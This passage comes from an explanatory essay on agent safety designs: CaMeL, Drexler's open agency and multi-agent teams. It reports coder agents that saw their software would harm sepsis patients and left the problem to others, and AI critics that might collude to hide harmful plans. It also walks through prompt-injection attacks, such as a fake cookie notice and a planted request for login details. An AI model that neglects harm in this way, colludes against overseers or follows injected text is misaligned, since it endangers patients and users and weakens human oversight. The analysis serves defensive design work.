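These tests probably overstate how well fixed plans work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to something it finds along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes, with about seven steps each. The tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a note on a checkout page telling the customer to log in first. According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model that Li's team tried. No attack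 succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the system completed no tasks. CaMeL also needs detailed rules for each new setting, which is why Ma and colleagues didn't run it on these tasks themselves.

A planner can prepare for surprises by writing a branch for each one, for example "if the page asks for a login, log in; otherwise continue". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues tried this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never saw the screen and had to anticipate whatever might appear there, so its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan existed only in case something went wrong.

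On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete as an ordinary agent, the split version completed 28 per cent at the first attempt and 57 per cent in at least one of five attempts. The second figure applies only if someone can tell which of the five attempts worked. The split version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. A related design, Fides, consults the planner again before every step while hiding untrusted results from it, and used almost 30 times as many.

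The division also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking the system. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, note that on simple tasks, planning first is slower than acting immediately. A planner may also split a job into so many pieces that they become hard to coordinate, or into so few that each is too hard for its executor.

### Harm that a fixed plan doesn't prevent

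Foerster and colleagues distinguish between protecting the structure of a plan and protecting the data that flows through it. If the planner never reads outside text, that text can't add steps or reorder them, but it can still affect which planned branch the system takes. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the system clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's website without departing from its plan. CaMeL's rules about data are meant to prevent such attacks, but Foerster's team left them out because it's hard to write a rule that separates harmless clicks from harmful ones. They tried two other safeguards, and attacks got past both.

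People can also carry out instructions hidden in outside text. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a hidden instruction to forward it to an outside address. A system that summarises the document may repeat the instruction to a member of staff, who then carries it out. In the dressings example, the planted line could make the quarantined model return "Tuesday, and please send the supplier your login details" instead of just a date. The interpreter would deliver this to Priya, and only her judgement would prevent her from sending the details.

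CaMeL assumes that both the user and the privileged model, which acts as the planner, can be trusted. If a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, the planner treats it as the user's own instructions. And if the planner writes a harmful plan, the interpreter is unlikely to block it. Suppose a manager asks for fewer recorded infections, and the planner writes a program that cancels half of the laboratory tests. Every value in the program comes from the hospital's own records, so the labels on the data give no grounds for blocking it. A rule against cancelling tests would stop the program, but someone would have to anticipate the need for that rule.

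So CaMeL doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument about dangerous plans, and it was designed for a different problem. But it does produce a complete plan that people or software can inspect before anything happens, which is useful to anyone worried about that argument. An agent that decides each step as it goes produces no such plan. How much this helps depends on how well the inspectors do, and people who approve AI actions often miss dangerous ones.

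Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each permitted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists this as one of three features that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on chatbots. For example, one step might copy a list of patients into the folder for an annual audit, and a later step might give an outside contractor access to that folder. A hospital may allow both actions, and an executor that sees only its own step can't know that together they disclose the patients' names. Dividing the work among more executors makes this worse, since each sees less of the whole.

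Someone can exploit this deliberately. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which found that people can combine two individually safe models to do harm that neither could reliably do alone. A harmful project usually contains many innocent tasks, and a careful model will help with those.

### Drexler's open agency model

CaMeL assumes that the planner is trustworthy and the outside world isn't. Eric Drexler, who had earlier proposed a model of many bounded AI services, wanted an arrangement that would work even if people couldn't fully trust the AI. He called it an open agency, meaning an organisation whose parts are visible, rather than a single agent that plans and acts in private.

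Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides the work into four roles. Several AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose a plan, advised by AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan.

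A hospital with too many infections might ask three models for plans. One proposes earlier catheter removal, another a new cleaning contract, and the third a reporting system that happens to discourage nurses from recording mild cases. Critics review all three plans, and one critic points out that the reporting system would hide infections. The managers choose the catheter plan, and the three planners have no further say. One agent then rewrites the ward protocol, another books the training sessions, and a third compares the infection counts with laboratory data every week.

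Drexler argued that this arrangement changes several classic worries about AI agents. One worry is that an agent may defend its goal against people who want to change it. Here the goal is a line in a prompt, which managers can change before asking for new plans. Another is that an agent may plan in secret, but in this arrangement a plan has to be written down before anyone can carry it out, and people can reject one that the planner explains badly. He accepted that single agents are fine for jobs that need fast decisions, such as driving a car. For large projects such as building a factory, he thought it would be a mistake to merge planning, management and auditing into one opaque process.

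The proposal divides roles, and one very capable model could in principle fill all of them. This makes the proposal easy to adopt, since a hospital could set it up with existing models. It also means the separation exists only in how people use the models. If the same model writes the plan, criticises it and carries it out, a flaw from its training is present in every role.

The obvious objection is that the systems might collude. A critic might keep quiet about a harmful plan because it shares the planner's aims or expects a favour in return. Drexler answered that people can make collusion harder by using many systems with different histories and goals, giving them opposed tasks, and limiting how freely they communicate and how often they deal with each other. Collusion is especially hard when a single defector can ruin it. If the hospital has five critics and any one of them can alert the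 managers, a planner with a harmful plan needs all five to stay silent. Drexler added that developers have reasons besides safety to build systems this way, since varied proposals and independent critics also produce better answers.

This shows that collusion isn't inevitable, which is all Drexler needed to answer people who thought it was. But the argument isn't based on an experiment, and it depends on conditions that current practice doesn't meet very well. A few companies make most of the leading models and train them on much of the same text, so the models may miss the same problems even if they never collude. If they do, a sixth critic adds little. Variety also costs money, because the hospital has to pay for several proposals it will reject and for critics from more than one company.

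Drexler's model handles surprises better than CaMeL because people can revise the plan whenever the monitors report a problem. But each revision is another chance for outside text to influence the planners. If the planners read the supplier's emails before writing the next plan, they also read anything an attacker has put there. The hospital could combine the two designs by having quarantined models prepare the reports, but the planners would then know less about what went wrong.

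### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Drexler assumed that dividing a task among many systems makes it easier to control. Srinivasan and colleagues tested how safety changes when a team of cooperative agents shares a job that one agent could do alone. In their basic team, a project manager read the task, split it into eight parts and gave one part to each of eight coders to build. The coders couldn't message each other. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five different models.

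One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from and was tested on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No software could do both, because staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 of the 100 patients and so missing at least half of the cases. The agents had to choose which aim to give up.

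With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's software did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that balanced page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A hospital therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or from the team's results on another task.

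Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who don't help because others are present. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some coders saw the problem but decided it was somebody else's responsibility. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they explain about 84 per cent of it.

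One weakness of this estimate is that the model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every label, but the patient deaths may still have influenced its labels. The explanation also fits the recommender less well, because Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap.

The attempted remedies are more informative, since the researchers changed the teams directly. Adding a group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when reviewers were told to check the safety of the whole system. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished software, with permission to change any part of it, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing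 up the work. It brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent, and nearly did so on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6.

The disappointing reviews count against designs that rely on critics, though the comparison with Drexler's model isn't exact. His critics compare whole plans before people choose one, whereas these reviewers checked pieces of software during the work. The coders' isolation is a closer match, because he recommended using many systems with little communication between them to guard against collusion. In this experiment, agents working under these conditions ignored anything outside their own part. A hospital that divides a job among AI systems to prevent them from conspiring may need to give one of them authority over the result, which also makes that system more dangerous if it can't be trusted.

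The researchers used only Claude models and chose tasks on which earlier work had found teams to be less safe. Their findings show that dividing up the work can make well-behaved models less safe, but not how often it does.

### Training the planner and the executor as one

Developers have also been moving away from the separation these designs depend on. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) describes a shift from agents that people assemble from parts to agents that learn the whole job in training. In the older kind, hand-written code controls how a language model's output is used, and may require a plan first, then a search, then a draft. In the newer kind, a single model has learned when to plan, when to use a tool and when to change its approach, and the code around it mostly carries out the actions it selects.

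OpenAI's models show the shift from scripted agents to agents trained with reinforcement learning. The company used this method to train o1 to reason and plan, then trained o3 to use tools in the middle of its reasoning. Its Deep Research agent, which searches the web and writes reports, was a version of o3 trained for that job, while early versions of Google's rival product followed a scripted sequence. Developers moved away from scripts partly because scripts break when something unexpected happens. They also had too few examples for a model to learn from, because hardly anyone writes down every search, dead end and change of mind behind a research report, and paying people to do so would be very expensive. With reinforcement learning, developers only have to score the finished report.

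This weakens the safety case for splitting in two ways. An agent trained like this works out each step from what it has just read, so it may never write down a complete plan for people to approve beforehand. Developers also reward the planning based on its results, so they reward misleading steps too if those steps raise the score. MONA limits this kind of training, and Scientist AI rules it out.

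A jointly trained model can still be part of a divided system. Foerster and colleagues used such models as planners and found that the choice of planner mattered far more than the choice of model that viewed and operated the screen. Of the nine planners they compared on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed the most, with 12, followed by Grok-4 with 10. Swapping the screen model changed the results by only about 3 points. They expect divided systems to become more useful as models get better at reasoning.

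But ordinary agents benefit from better reasoning too, and developers will keep choosing them if the gap stays this wide. The figures from Ma and colleagues show no clear trend. GPT-5.4-mini completed 68 per cent as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the best of the five models as an ordinary agent, completed only 43 per cent as many.
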